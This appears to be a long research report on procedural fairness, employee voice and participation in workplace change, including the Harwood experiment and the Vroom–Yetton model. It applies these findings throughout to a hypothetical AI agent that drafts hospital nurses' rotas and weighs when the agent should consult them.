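How much voice matters to people also depends on what they stand to lose. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed results from 45 independent samples on subjects including layoffs, pay freezes, smoking bans and drug tests. They found that fair procedures make the most difference to people who get a bad outcome, and that a bad outcome does the most damage when the procedure was also unfair. In an experiment by Greenberg that they describe, participants did clerical work and had a chance to steal money. They stole the most when the experimenter had both paid and treated them unfairly.

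The pattern held in American, German, Dutch and Hong Kong samples. But every study in Brockner and Wiesenfeld's table found a significant interaction between outcome and procedure, so the table doesn't show how often researchers looked for one and didn't find it. If the pattern is as robust as they believed, an agent should expect a consultation to matter most to the nurse who loses her early shifts, while the colleagues whose weekends improve may hardly care how the change was decided.

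A fair procedure can also lower the loser's self-esteem, because she may conclude that she deserved the result. After an unfair one, she can blame the decision-maker instead. Brockner, Heuer and colleagues (2002), in *High procedural fairness heightens the effect of outcome favorability on self-evaluations*, asked 276 American police officers about a recent encounter with a colleague. Officers who got a better outcome tended to have higher self-esteem, but only if they thought the colleague had treated them fairly. The relationship was weak. Outcome, procedure and their interaction together accounted for about 3 percent of the differences in self-esteem. This relationship is also unlikely to matter for a rota, because an inconvenient shift is not a judgment of a nurse's worth. It could matter more if an agent ranked nurses for promotion after a fair hearing.

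Culture affects how much people mind not being consulted. In an experiment in *Culture and Procedural Justice* (Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues, 2001), 136 American business students and 118 Chinese trade students imagined working for a company going through major changes. Their new manager either consulted staff repeatedly before deciding, or decided and then announced the result. The Americans' commitment to the company averaged 3.57 out of 5 under the manager who consulted and 2.63 under the one who didn't. The Chinese students averaged 3.60 and 3.27. In a second experiment, on a seven-point scale, the difference was 1.51 points among American students and 1.01 among Mexicans.

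The researchers attributed this to power distance, the extent to which people see inequalities of power as natural and even desirable. Once they allowed for each student's own beliefs about power, nationality no longer made a significant difference. The Chinese students also saw less difference between the two managers in the first place, which may explain part of the gap. Voice still had a clear effect in every group, so the results aren't a reason for an agent to skip consulting people in countries with steeper hierarchies. An agent also can't infer from a nurse's nationality whether she wants a say.

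The size of the voice effect is hard to give as a single number. Brockner and Wiesenfeld decided against a meta-analysis, which would have pooled the studies' results, because the studies measured such different reactions, from theft to organizational commitment. Effects also vary widely between experiments. In the first creativity contest, voice raised fairness ratings by a little over a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. Among the Americans in the second culture experiment, the manager who consulted raised commitment by nearly two standard deviations. Besides using a different measure, the culture experiments described a manager's whole style, while the contest offered four minutes of writing. One request for comments on a draft rota is closer to the contest, so the smaller figure is probably a better guide to its effect.

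### When the decision-maker is an AI

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) found 39 empirical studies, up to March 2021, of how fair people think algorithmic decisions are. Almost all the data came from Western democracies, and only seven of the studies concerned work, especially hiring. Much of this research compares how people react to the same decision when it comes from a person and when it comes from a machine, which doesn't show whether people want to be heard by a machine.

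In *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020), a paper on personnel decisions, David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon argued that people see algorithms as reductionist, which is one reason they might want to be heard. Jiang, Qin and colleagues explain in *Who should be first?* (2023) that people believe an algorithm neglects a person's qualitative characteristics and the circumstances in which they appear. A nurse might think that the agent treats her as a contract and a number of hours. Voice could help by letting her tell the agent what its data leave out, but it won't help if she thinks the agent can't understand her or will ignore whatever doesn't fit its calculation.

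The closest test of whether being heard by an AI matters comes from law. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) asked American participants to rate the fairness of decisions by human and AI judges. In the first scenarios, as NCSC (2023) summarizes them, someone was refused a refund for a damaged camera, was denied bail or got the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The scenarios varied in whether there was a hearing and whether the judge's reasoning was easy to understand. Participants thought human judges were fairer overall. But a hearing raised the fairness ratings of both kinds of judge, so participants saw some point in speaking to a machine. An AI judge that held a hearing or gave clear reasons could seem about as fair as a human judge who did not.

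In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues also found that the human judges' advantage had more to do with beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than with whether the judge understood the person or gave them a voice. This is mildly encouraging for agents because people can check their accuracy. A ward could compare six months of the agent's rotas with six months of the manager's.

However, reading about a hearing is very different from pleading for bail in front of a machine. A feature in The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges are "just computing" and can't reproduce the feeling that someone has listened to you. The experiments don't refute this, because nobody in them had anything at stake, but they do count against the stronger claim that people see no value in a hearing before an AI. Language models have also improved a great deal since 2022, and a current agent can ask a sensible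 follow-up question about a nurse's childcare. That may make nurses feel more heard, or it may feel hollow if the rota doesn't change.

In *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024), participants who got an unfavorable decision thought it fairer, and reacted less negatively, when it came from an AI than when it came from a human. They saw the AI as unemotional. The difference shrank when the researchers reminded people that AI can be biased. The six experiments used scenarios about workplace disputes and resource allocation, and their 2,794 participants included business students in Asia and working adults in the United States.

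People can have different worries about a decision, which may explain why this seems to contradict the work on reductionism. A nurse who suspects the manager of favoritism may welcome an unemotional scheduler, while one with unusual family circumstances may dread that it will overlook them. Consultation helps with the second worry but could revive the concern about favoritism. If the agent gives the best weekend to whoever writes the most moving message, the nurses may decide that it has favorites too.

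In experiments on hiring interviews and promotions, Jiang and colleagues found that people thought the process less fair when a human made the first cut and an AI made the final choice than when the order was reversed. People felt that having the final say gave the AI more power than its abilities justified, although this mattered less when the AI was highly capable. The result favors having the agent draft the rota and the manager decide after the nurses have commented. The advantage of a human final decision may shrink as agents improve and people get used to them.

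### What job seekers value in an AI hiring system

If people want recourse only because it corrects mistakes, they should want it less from a system that makes few. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tested this with 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision and whether the system wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 percent of qualified applicants. They also randomly varied whether it offered each of four features: an explanation, an independent audit for bias, an appeal to a human after a rejection, and an opt-out that let applicants choose human evaluation from the start.

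| Change to the system | Average increase in the chance that a job seeker chose it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| 10 percent wrongful rejections instead of 30 | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Appeal | 15.6 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

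Applicants valued having a human in the decision about as much as a two-thirds cut in wrongful rejections. They valued the audit least of the features, perhaps because it protects groups and gives a rejected individual nothing to use. Similarly, an audit of a hospital's scheduling agent probably wouldn't satisfy a nurse who wants her shift back.

Job seekers valued an appeal about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10 percent or 30 percent of qualified applicants, although an appeal should be worth three times as much for catching mistakes at the higher rate. Because a study can fail to find a significant difference simply by being too small, Wang and colleagues decided in advance to treat a change of less than five percentage points as negligible. Appeal and the opt-out stayed within an even stricter limit of three points, and the audit stayed within five. Human involvement did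 not stay within five points. It added 28.5 points at the lowest error rate, 28.9 at the middle one and 23.9 at the highest, so if anything people valued it less when the AI made more mistakes.

This is compatible with Brockner and Wiesenfeld's finding that procedures matter most to people with bad outcomes. They compared people who had won with people who had lost, whereas the job seekers chose a system before knowing how it would treat them.

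The finding fits the idea that people value recourse partly for the respect it shows, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish this from two other explanations. Applicants may have assumed that a company whose AI makes many mistakes would also handle appeals badly, so the greater need for appeals and the lower trust in them could cancel out. Applicants may also have taken the existence of an appeal as a hint that the system's true error rate was lower than stated.

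The results also apply only partly to an agent at work. The job seekers stated preferences between hypothetical systems whose features had no drawbacks, whereas real appeals take time and often fail. A nurse can't leave her ward as easily as an applicant can look for work elsewhere, and her colleagues' shifts depend on hers. Most importantly, the study tested appeals after a decision, not voice before one. It is evidence about what Leventhal calls correctability, and letting nurses contest a published rota does not amount to consulting them about it.

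One smaller result shows that compliance alone is not evidence of buy-in, as with Barnard's zone of indifference. The job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 on average, but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8 percent doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but intended to apply anyway.

### Letting people adjust the algorithm

People can also influence an algorithm by changing its output themselves. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were far more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. Wang and colleagues point out that this preference persisted even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecasts much. People seemed to care more about having some control than about how much they had.

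On the ward, the agent could let each nurse move one shift a month without giving a reason. This might win more acceptance than a long questionnaire, and unlike a sympathetic reply, it would help with the childcare. But an employer could also use the finding to manipulate nurses, by offering adjustments too small to matter and gaining their acceptance, at least until they worked out what had happened and felt the frustration that Folger described. The finding also may not carry over to the ward, because the participants were deciding whether to use a forecasting tool, and nurses don't get to choose whether the rota applies to them.

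Kohei Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (2021) tested a similar idea in a field experiment at a drinks vending machine business, where an algorithm advised workers on which products to stock. The workers were more willing to follow its advice when it took their sales forecasts into account. This is closer to an agent at work than studies with imaginary judges, since the employees were making real decisions about their daily tasks. But they were contributing their expertise about customers, whereas a nurse who explains her childcare situation is asking the agent to weigh her interests, and it may have to turn her down.

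None of these experiments had an AI ask employees what they wanted and then make a decision about their working lives. The research on human managers gives good reason to expect some benefit from asking, and the robot court experiments suggest that some of it remains when a machine listens. How much remains depends largely on which explanation of the voice effect is right, and a trial on real wards could help to find out. The agent would ask nurses for comments on the rota in some wards, and the manager would ask the same questions in others. In half the wards in each group, the nurses would know that the rota was already final. If nurses mainly want influence, it should make little difference who asks, and commenting on a final rota should do little good. If they mainly want recognition, the manager's questions should help even when nothing can change, and the agent's might not.

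## What participation achieves and costs in organizational change

A nurse may think a consultation about new shifts was fair and still privately swap back to her old ones. The ward manager wants less overtime, so she needs to know whether involving the nurses changes what they do. Researchers have studied this question in workplaces since the 1940s as "participation", which covers anything from answering a questionnaire to redesigning one's own job.

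### The Harwood pajama factory

The most famous experiment took place in 1947 at the Harwood Manufacturing Corporation's pajama factory in Marion, Virginia. Harwood paid by the piece, and when managers changed a job they also set a new rate for it. Workers often responded by slowing down, complaining or quitting. Lester Coch, the personnel manager, and John French, a psychologist who advised the company, wanted to see whether workers would react this way less if they had a say in the change. The changes were minor. Pressers, for example, had to stack finished pajamas in boxes instead of on flat pieces of cardboard.

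| Group | How managers introduced the change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 pressers | Managers announced the new job and rate, gave competition as the reason and took questions | Output fell and hardly recovered, and 17 percent of the group quit within 40 days |
| 13 folders | The group heard a fuller case for the change, then chose representatives who helped design the job and set the rate | Output was back to standard in about two weeks, and nobody quit |
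| Two groups, of 8 and 7 | Everyone helped design the job and set the rate | Output recovered faster still and ended about 14 percent above its old level, and nobody quit |

Coch and French published these results in 1948 as *Overcoming Resistance to Change*, which also describes a second trial. The managers had split up the pressers after a month, and two and a half months later they brought 13 of them back together for another pressing job. This time all 13 helped plan it, and they soon reached the target. This may be the best evidence in the paper because the same people reacted differently, although the angriest pressers had probably left by then.

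The experiment is still the standard reference on the subject. Warrick (2025) calls it the first major study of resistance to change.

### Problems with the experiment

The 17 percent of pressers who quit were only three people, and none of the 28 people in the other groups quit. If participation had made no difference, there would still have been about a 1 in 19 chance that all three were pressers.

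The pressers, the group that got no say, also differed from the others before the experiment began because they had practice in resisting. According to *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* (Desmond and Wilson, 2018), the psychologist Kurt Lewin, whose ideas guided the research, had singled them out for holding down their output and turning on a colleague who produced too much.

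The groups also received different explanations. Managers showed the participating groups two garments and said that one had sold in 1946 for twice the price of the other in 1947. The pressers got no such demonstration. In a 1981 critique, Bartlem and Locke argued that differences like these, including how fair the new pay rates seemed, might explain the results even if participation had no effect. Desmond and Wilson doubt that the garments were representative, since consumer prices rose 17 percent between June 1946 and March 1947. The garment's price may really have halved, but the workers had no independent way to check.

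A union official might have checked for them. The workers had voted in 1946 to join the International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union, which was supposed to negotiate their piece rates. William Gomberg, a senior official there, later said the union had not known about the experiment. Harwood's head, Alfred Marrow, thought that improbable but agreed that the company had not announced it. Desmond and Wilson report that a first draft of the 1948 paper mentioned a strong union, but that the published version did not. Some workers walked out around the time of the experiment. Gomberg linked the walkout to tension over rates, while Marrow called it a quarrel inside the union.

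It is also unclear how much the workers decided. Hardman (1971), in *Participation and Worker Satisfaction*, called their participation "relatively trivial" because management had already decided on the changes and the groups only approved plans for carrying them out. On the ward, this would be like telling the nurses that overtime must fall and letting them work out the rota. Working out the rota may matter a good deal to them, but they would have no say in whether to cut overtime.

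### Norway and other repetitions

French repeated the experiment with Joachim Israel and Dagfinn Ås in a Norwegian footwear factory, publishing the results in 1960. Nine four-person groups were switching to new products. Five of them took part in decisions about the switch, and the other four got the usual treatment. Output did not differ between the two sets of groups. The researchers suggested that the decisions had too little to do with output, and that the workers had their own norms about how much to produce. Participation did seem to improve attitudes, but mainly among workers who thought it was legitimate to have that much say.

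Desmond and Wilson point out that the unions knew about this experiment and that it got much less attention than the original. Earlier results at Harwood were also fragile. After groups of workers set their own targets in 1943, Lewin announced a "substantial permanent increase in production", but production fell steeply within months, and French at first could not reproduce the gains.

*The Role of Alfred J Marrow and the Harwood Manufacturing Corporation* (Burnes, 2019) describes a later Harwood program for new recruits, in which 6 percent left within 13 weeks, compared with around 55 percent of a control group. However, the figures come from Marrow, who headed the company and was a gifted publicist for participation.

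### What the reviews found

In 1979, Edwin Locke and David Schweiger compared studies of participative and directive management. Participation led to higher productivity in 22 percent of the studies and lower productivity in another 22 percent, with no clear difference in the rest. Satisfaction was higher under participation in about 60 percent of studies. These counts give small and large studies equal weight and don't measure the size of the effects.

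In 1994, John Wagner reanalyzed one favorable review of research on participation and compared the result with ten other reviews. He concluded that they all supported the finding that participation can improve both performance and satisfaction, but by so little on average that its practical value is in question.

Some of the larger effects in this literature may come from the way researchers measured them. In the 1980s, Wagner and Richard Gooding found that the average correlation between participation and its supposed results was 0.39 when the same people reported both, but only 0.12 when researchers used more than one method. Participation therefore accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in results in the first case and under 2 percent in the second (the squares of the correlations). People who like their manager may report both that she consults them and that they work hard. A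 hospital that surveyed nurses to judge its agent's consultations could overestimate their effect for the same reason, and it would do better to count overtime hours and shift swaps.

The average also combines kinds of participation that have different effects. *Effects of Participation in Decision Making on Performance and Employee Attitudes* (2007) pooled 36 studies of quality circles, small groups of employees who meet to solve problems in their own work, and found moderate effects on performance and small ones on attitudes. In contrast, Cawley, Keeping and Levy (1998) found a correlation of 0.61 between participating in one's own performance appraisal and reacting well to it. For most reactions, having a say for its own sake mattered more than influencing the result. Self-reports probably account for part of that correlation, but the contrast is plausible because quality circles draw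 on what employees know about the work, while appraisals are about the employees themselves.

Most of the reviews also left out democratically run companies, where employees have real power (Weber, Unterrainer and Hoege, 2019). The small averages therefore describe participation that managers grant and can take back, which is also the kind an agent could offer.

### A stronger field experiment

A more recent experiment, in a clothing factory in China, had far more participants than Harwood. Researchers randomly assigned 65 sewing groups, with 1,752 workers in all, to two kinds of morning meeting. In 34 groups, the supervisor lectured as usual while a research assistant watched. In the other 31, once a week for six weeks, an assistant got the workers to discuss their own tasks and methods for 20 minutes, and the supervisor was told to keep quiet.

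The workers earned only piece rates, so their pay measured their output. Those in the discussion groups earned 10.6 percent more over the six weeks, with a margin of error from about 3 to 19 percent. They didn't work longer hours. In the six weeks after the meetings stopped, the gain averaged 10.7 percent.

This shows that a little participation can have a substantial effect, even in a factory whose managers openly valued hierarchy. But the workers were discussing how to do jobs they already had, and they kept the extra money. Nobody was trying to get them to accept a change. A nurse who comments on a rota that takes away her early shifts is in a much worse position. Research on laws that put employees' representatives on company boards has found little or no effect on firms' performance, so the benefit may depend on people discussing work they do themselves.

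### Edict, persuasion and participation

Paul Nutt's *Tactics of Implementation* (1986) profiled 91 attempts at planned change and sorted them by how managers had tried to get each plan adopted. Edicts, in which the manager announced the change, worked in 43 percent of cases. Persuasion, in which experts or staff sold a plan they had developed, worked in 75 percent, as did participation, in which managers handed part of the decision to a group of those affected. What Nutt called intervention worked in every case, but fewer than a fifth of the managers used it. They first showed people that current performance was inadequate and then guided the search for a remedy themselves.

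Nutt's later article *Surprising But True* (1999) covered 356 decisions and found that half failed. He again blamed managers who imposed solutions and recommended getting key people to participate.

Nutt mainly counted a decision as a success if the organization put it to use and, in the later work, was still using it two years on. This is a sensible test of buy-in, which Boston's school schedule would have failed, but it is a poor test of whether a plan was good, because organizations also keep using bad plans. Nutt also didn't assign the tactics. Managers may issue edicts when they are short of time or already facing opposition, and those changes might have failed whatever tactic they used. The gap between 43 and 75 percent is therefore probably larger than the effect of switching tactics.

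If the equal results for persuasion and participation hold up, a manager who explains a good plan well may be as successful at getting people to use it as one who shares the decision. But persuasion does less to improve the plan, because people who only hear the case for it may never mention what is wrong with it.

### When resistance carries information

Managers often describe resistance to change as a psychological obstacle in employees. Dent, in *Challenging "resistance to change"*, traces this view to a misreading of Lewin, who used "resistance" to mean a force in the whole system that acts on managers and employees alike. Burnes (2015), in *Understanding Resistance to Change*, stresses that Coch and French, who are sometimes blamed for the same idea, attributed resistance to the context of a change rather than to the individual.

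Jeffrey Ford, Laurie Ford and Angelo D'Amelio argued in *Resistance to Change: The Rest of the Story* (2008) that "resistance" is a label applied by the people promoting a change, who have an interest in blaming others if it goes badly. Promoters can also provoke resistance themselves, for example by breaking earlier promises or overselling the benefits. Objections can be useful because they keep a proposal under discussion, show that people care enough to engage with it, and may point to real defects. The paper is a theoretical argument and doesn't measure how often objections are right. Hood and Bartunek (2022), in *Encouraging employees' active feedback & participation when rolling out major changes*, similarly hold that active responses from employees can lead to valuable improvements.

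People also resist changes because they have something to lose. A nurse who has had every Friday night off for ten years may call a new rota unsafe because "I like my Fridays" sounds weak. At Harwood, the pressers filed grievances about their new piece rate. Coch and French reported that the rate turned out to be slightly generous when it was checked, and they treated the complaints as a sign of hostility. Gomberg said that Coch showed him charts explaining the workers' aggression and offered either to raise the rate or to have the union cooperate with him. Gomberg wanted a settlement of the rate and got one. Coch and Gomberg disagreed about whether the complaints were evidence about the pay or about the workers, and the company that had set the rate also reported the check.

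Several kinds of evidence could help to tell a defect from a defended position:

- **A prediction that someone can check.** "Thursday nights will have nobody who can run the dialysis machines" is either true or false, whoever says it and for whatever reason.
- **Objections from people who gain.** If a nurse whose weekends improve also says that the handovers are too short, self-interest is an unlikely explanation.
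- **What happens when the loss goes away.** If the nurse gets her Fridays back and stops talking about safety, her Fridays were probably the issue. If she goes on about it, the rota may be unsafe.
- **A trial.** Two weeks on the new rota will show whether the problems people predicted occur, although opponents can also make a trial fail.

None of these tests can show whether a loss matters. The nurse with childcare is defending her own position, but she is also telling the manager about problems the rota will cause. A self-interested objection can be correct, so an agent should check the nurse's claims before speculating about her motives.

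### The 70 percent claim and popular advice

Writers on management often say that 70 percent of change programs fail, usually to argue for taking participation or some other method more seriously. In *Do 70 Per Cent of All Organizational Change Initiatives Really Fail?* (2011), Mark Hughes examined five published versions of the claim and found no valid and reliable evidence for any of them. In one early source, a 1993 book on redesigning business processes, Michael Hammer and James Champy called their own figure of 50 to 70 percent an unscientific estimate.

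A single failure rate would make little sense anyway, because it would lump together mergers and new software, and changes that achieved nothing and changes that achieved half of their goals. Nutt's figure of one in two at least rests on a definition and a set of cases, but those cases were not a random sample of all decisions. The 70 percent figure probably appears many times in the training text of an agent built on a language model, but the agent should not use it to scare a manager into consulting more people.

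The best-known advice has a similar weakness. John Kotter based his eight steps, which begin with creating a sense of urgency, on observing companies, without testing the steps against alternatives. *Successful Organizational Change* (2018), by Jeroen Stouten, Denise Rousseau and David De Cremer, compares seven popular models, including Kotter's, with the research. Its own ten recommendations start with getting the facts about the problem and checking whether the organization is ready for change. Participation appears further down, as one of several practices that support a change, alongside goal-setting, learning and fair treatment.

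On the ward, an agent following Kotter might open with an alarming message about overtime. An agent taking the other approach would first find out why the overtime occurs, and might discover that most of it comes from late handovers that no rota can fix. However, the research behind the ten recommendations is uneven, and little research tests them as a sequence. For example, evidence that goal-setting works in general doesn't prove that it works as the seventh step of a reorganization.

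### What participation costs

Participation takes staff time. If 12 nurses spend 15 minutes each on a draft rota, the ward loses three hours of nursing time, which is worthwhile if the rota saves 40 hours of overtime a month. But if the agent makes 30 small adjustments a month and asks every nurse about each one, at five minutes a reply, the nurses would spend 30 hours a month answering and the ward would lose most of the benefit.

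Delay does harm even if collecting comments takes no extra work. Waiting two weeks for comments on that rota means about 20 more hours of overtime. For a change that fixes a danger to patients, two weeks could be far too long.

A good plan can also get worse as its author makes concessions. If three nurses write in and the agent restores all their early shifts, the saving may shrink from 40 hours to 15, and the nine who said nothing will have to cover the shifts that nobody wanted. Some concessions do fix a flaw in the plan, so the agent needs to work out what each one would make worse, and for whom.

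Finally, consultation tends to favor people who benefit from current arrangements. They know what they will lose, while those who would gain may not know it yet or may not have been hired. In Boston, families who liked the new start times were apparently much quieter than those who didn't. The economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991 that uncertainty about who will gain can be enough to create this bias, even if everyone votes. Suppose seven of the 12 nurses would gain from a new rota and five would lose by the same amount. Five of those who would gain know it. The other seven nurses know only that two of them will gain and five will lose, so each expects to lose and votes no. The rota fails seven to five, even though most of the nurses would have gained.

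An agent could remove that uncertainty by showing each nurse her own shifts before asking what she thinks. The two hidden winners would then know that they gain, and the vote would go the other way. But the five losers would also know that they lose, and might fight harder. In Boston, families revolted after they saw the times for their own schools.

Besides taking time, participation can leave workers producing more without a matching increase in compensation. Desmond and Wilson found this at Harwood among the workers who designed their own jobs. They object that the Harwood researchers treated management's goals as the whole organization's goals. If a hospital judges its agent's consultations only by whether overtime falls, it could come to treat the nurses' agreement as one more way to cut costs.

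### When an agent proposes the change

All these findings concern changes that people proposed, so applying them to an agent is partly guesswork. Information is the benefit most likely to carry over. A nurse's knowledge that Thursday handovers run late is just as useful to an agent as to a manager, and perhaps more so, because the agent has no experience of working shifts. But she has to be willing to share it. She may be franker with an agent because she worries less about gossip, or more guarded because it keeps a record.

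The gains from letting people design their own work might also carry over, because they need not depend on a relationship with whoever proposes the change. The agent could state the limits, such as minimum staffing and a ceiling on overtime, let the nurses build the rota within them, and check the result. This is close to what the participating groups did at Harwood. The evidence for higher output is mixed, but the idea is easy to try on one ward.

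Nutt's success rates are harder to apply to an AI agent. An agent that publishes a finished rota is issuing an edict, which might succeed less than 43 percent of the time because the agent lacks a manager's standing, or more often if the nurses regard it as neutral. Persuasion comes most naturally to a language model, but the persuaders in Nutt's cases were human, so their 75 percent success rate doesn't show how nurses would respond to the same pitch from software.

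*Goal-setting participation and goal commitment* (Sholihin, Pike and colleagues, 2011) reports that, among 54 managers at a British financial firm, those who helped set their own goals were more committed to them, mainly because they thought the process was fairer. It is still unclear how much of that effect remains when software runs the process.

The demands on people's time change more predictably. An agent can redraft a rota in seconds, so the manager's time is no longer a reason to avoid consultation, but the nurses still need as long as before to read a draft and think about it. An agent can also propose many more changes than a manager could, so the organization has to weigh the small average benefit of asking against a much larger number of questions.

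## A rule for deciding when to consult

Participation has a small average benefit, but the average includes both changes that needed people's help and changes that didn't. An agent that makes 30 changes a month needs a way to pick out the few worth discussing. Managers have had such a method since 1973, when Victor Vroom and Philip Yetton published *Leadership and Decision-Making*.

Vroom and Yetton began by collecting leaders' accounts of two decisions each had made, one successful and one a clear failure. According to *The Historical Background of Expert System*, a history on Decision Making for Leaders' website for users of the model, the collection grew to over a thousand decisions and showed no simple relationship between how far leaders involved their teams and how well the decisions turned out. Vroom and Yetton therefore tried to match the amount of participation to the problem.

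### The Vroom–Yetton model

The model gives a leader five ways to make a decision that affects a group.

| Process | What the leader does | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Autocratic I | Decides alone with the information at hand | The agent writes the rota from contracts and leave records and publishes it |
| Autocratic II | Gets facts from subordinates, then decides alone | The agent asks each nurse which days she can't work, without showing her a draft |
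| Consultative I | Shares the problem with people one at a time, hears their ideas, then decides | The agent sends each nurse the draft and passes her comments to the manager, who decides |
| Consultative II | Shares the problem with the whole group, hears their ideas, then decides | The nurses discuss the draft together, and the manager decides |
| Group II | Chairs a discussion and accepts whatever solution the group supports | The nurses agree on a rota, and the manager adopts it |

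Both consultative processes are consultation as this report uses the word. Group II goes further because the nurses make the decision, and an agent can't offer them that role unless the manager has agreed to let them decide.

To choose a process, the leader answers seven questions about the problem.

| Question | Answer for the new rota |
|---|---|
| Are some solutions better than others? | Yes, because an unsafe rota could harm patients |
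| Does the leader have enough information to decide well alone? | No, because the nurse's childcare isn't in the records |
| Is the problem structured, so that the leader knows what is missing and how to compare solutions? | Yes, because the agent can ask about availability and count overtime hours |
| Does carrying out the decision depend on subordinates' acceptance? | Yes, because the nurses can swap their shifts back in private |
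| Would they almost certainly accept a decision the leader made alone? | No |
| Do they share the organization's goals in solving the problem? | Doubtful, because some nurses rely on overtime pay |
| Are they likely to disagree about the best solution? | Yes, because somebody has to work Fridays |

Seven rules then eliminate processes based on the answers. The first three protect the quality of the decision and the other four protect its acceptance.

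| Rule | When it applies | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Quality matters and the leader lacks information | Autocratic I |
| Goal congruence | Quality matters and subordinates don't share the goals | Group II |
| Unstructured problem | Quality matters, the leader lacks information and the problem is unstructured | Autocratic I and II, consultative I |
| Acceptance | Acceptance matters and is doubtful if the leader decides alone | Autocratic I and II |
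| Conflict | Acceptance matters and is doubtful, and subordinates are likely to disagree | Autocratic I and II, consultative I |
| Fairness | Acceptance matters and is doubtful, but quality doesn't matter | Everything except group II |
| Acceptance priority | Acceptance matters and is doubtful, and subordinates share the goals | Everything except group II |

For the rota, the information rule removes autocratic I, and the acceptance rule removes autocratic II as well. The conflict rule removes consultative I, since several nurses will want the same Fridays off. If some would rather keep their overtime pay, the goal congruence rule removes group II, leaving only consultative II. The nurses should then discuss the draft together before the manager decides.

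But suppose the manager believes that all 12 nurses want less overtime. The acceptance priority rule then leaves only group II, and the nurses write the rota themselves. So whether the nurses advise or decide depends on one judgment about their motives. A manager who wants to keep control has an incentive to judge that they don't share her goals, and an agent has little evidence for making that judgment.

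The rules are easy to automate. In the 1970s Peter Fuss, a director at Bell Labs, built a hand-held box with switches for the features of the problem and lights for the processes the rules still allowed. When the rules allow several, one version of the model is used to choose the quickest, and another to choose for the long-term benefits of involving people, regardless of time.

According to Decision Making for Leaders, the rules exclude none of the five processes in almost half of a typical set of problems. Suppose a coding agent wants to change how a program writes dates in its log. The agent has all the information it needs, and the few engineers who read the log share its goal and will almost certainly accept the change. No rule applies, so the agent may use any of the five processes, including a meeting to reach consensus. In 1988, Vroom and Arthur Jago replaced the yes-or-no answers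 with answers on a scale, and the rules with equations that score each process.

### How well the model predicts success

In 1978, Vroom and Jago tested the model on 181 decisions that 96 managers had made without knowing it. The managers rated 68 percent of their decisions as successful when they had used a process the model allowed, compared with 22 percent of the rest. Field found a much smaller difference in a 1982 laboratory experiment with 276 business students in groups of four. He assigned the processes, so the difference couldn't be due to able leaders choosing the recommended process more often. About 49 percent of the decisions that followed the model were effective, compared with 36 percent of the others.

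Part of the drop from 46 percentage points to 13 may come from how managers remember their own conduct, though students in a laboratory also differ from managers in many other ways. *The Impact of Leaders' Implicit Theories of Employee Participation* (1999) reports an experiment in which researchers told leaders to act either autocratically or participatively, then gave them good, bad or no feedback on performance. After good feedback, leaders described their own behavior as closer to their ideas of what effective leaders do. A manager whose decision went well may likewise remember listening more than she did. Group members' descriptions also shifted, but only for leaders told to be participative, so interviewing subordinates wouldn't fully remove the bias. When Field and Robert House compared managers' reports with their subordinates' in 1990, only the managers' reports supported the model.

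In Vroom and Jago's own summary of six studies, decisions consistent with the model were about twice as likely to succeed. For the reasons above, the true advantage is probably smaller.

*The use of participation in decision making* (Brown and Finstuen, 1993) compared the 1973 and 1988 versions using 132 real decisions, half successful and half unsuccessful, collected from 36 military officers. The older version did well at predicting which decisions had succeeded. The newer one failed at this when the researchers considered only the highest-scoring process, but it did well at separating relatively good processes from poor ones. If this holds generally, an agent should use such calculations to rule out bad ways of deciding, and shouldn't take small differences between the remaining scores seriously. Brown and Finstuen also doubted that busy leaders could use either version, because the calculations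 were complex. An agent can do the arithmetic easily, but it still needs sound answers to the questions.

The model may also work better in some organizations than in others. Erffmeyer (1983), in *The Vroom-Yetton Model of Decision Making*, had 42 leaders each describe five decisions they were facing at the time, so that they couldn't pick cases with hindsight. Three to five of each leader's subordinates also rated the decisions. Decisions that followed the model won more acceptance among both nurses and business managers, and they also seemed more effective among the nurses and better in quality among the managers. Following the model made no detectable difference among university administrators or fraternity and sorority presidents. The result for nurses is encouraging for the ward, but 42 leaders in four groups is a small sample.

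Margerison and Glube (1979), in *Leadership Decision-Making*, studied 47 small franchised firms run by their owners. Owners who largely agreed with the model had workers who were more productive and more satisfied with their supervision. This doesn't show that the model caused the difference, because good managers may also do many other things well.

The conflict rule assumes that people who disagree will settle their differences if they talk together, but a meeting could also harden their positions. According to *Participation Under Conditions of Conflict* (Ettling and Jago, 1988), earlier studies had supported the other six rules but not this one. Ettling and Jago gave 40 groups of five people a task likely to cause disagreement. Groups that discussed it together supported the leader's solution significantly more than groups whose members spoke to the leader one at a time. The quality of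 the solution didn't explain the difference.

This result is awkward for agents because the easiest way for them to consult 12 nurses is to message each one separately. Each nurse would then see what she loses without hearing why a colleague needs Friday off. The agent might do better to show everyone the same draft and leave the discussion to a ward meeting. But one experiment on short-lived groups is weak evidence for the rule, especially since a nurse may be unwilling to describe her family circumstances in front of 11 colleagues.

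All of these tests involved human leaders. *A Test of the Vroom‐Yetton Decision Model in Seven Field Settings* (Pate and Heiman, 1987) warns that the model will give bad advice if its assumptions about how people respond to leaders are wrong. Nobody has established that those assumptions hold for software. The model's questions probably carry over to agents better than its rules do. An agent should still ask itself what it doesn't know and whether the nurses would accept a rota it wrote alone, but it can't assume the answers would be the same as for the manager.

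### Why uncertainty is not enough

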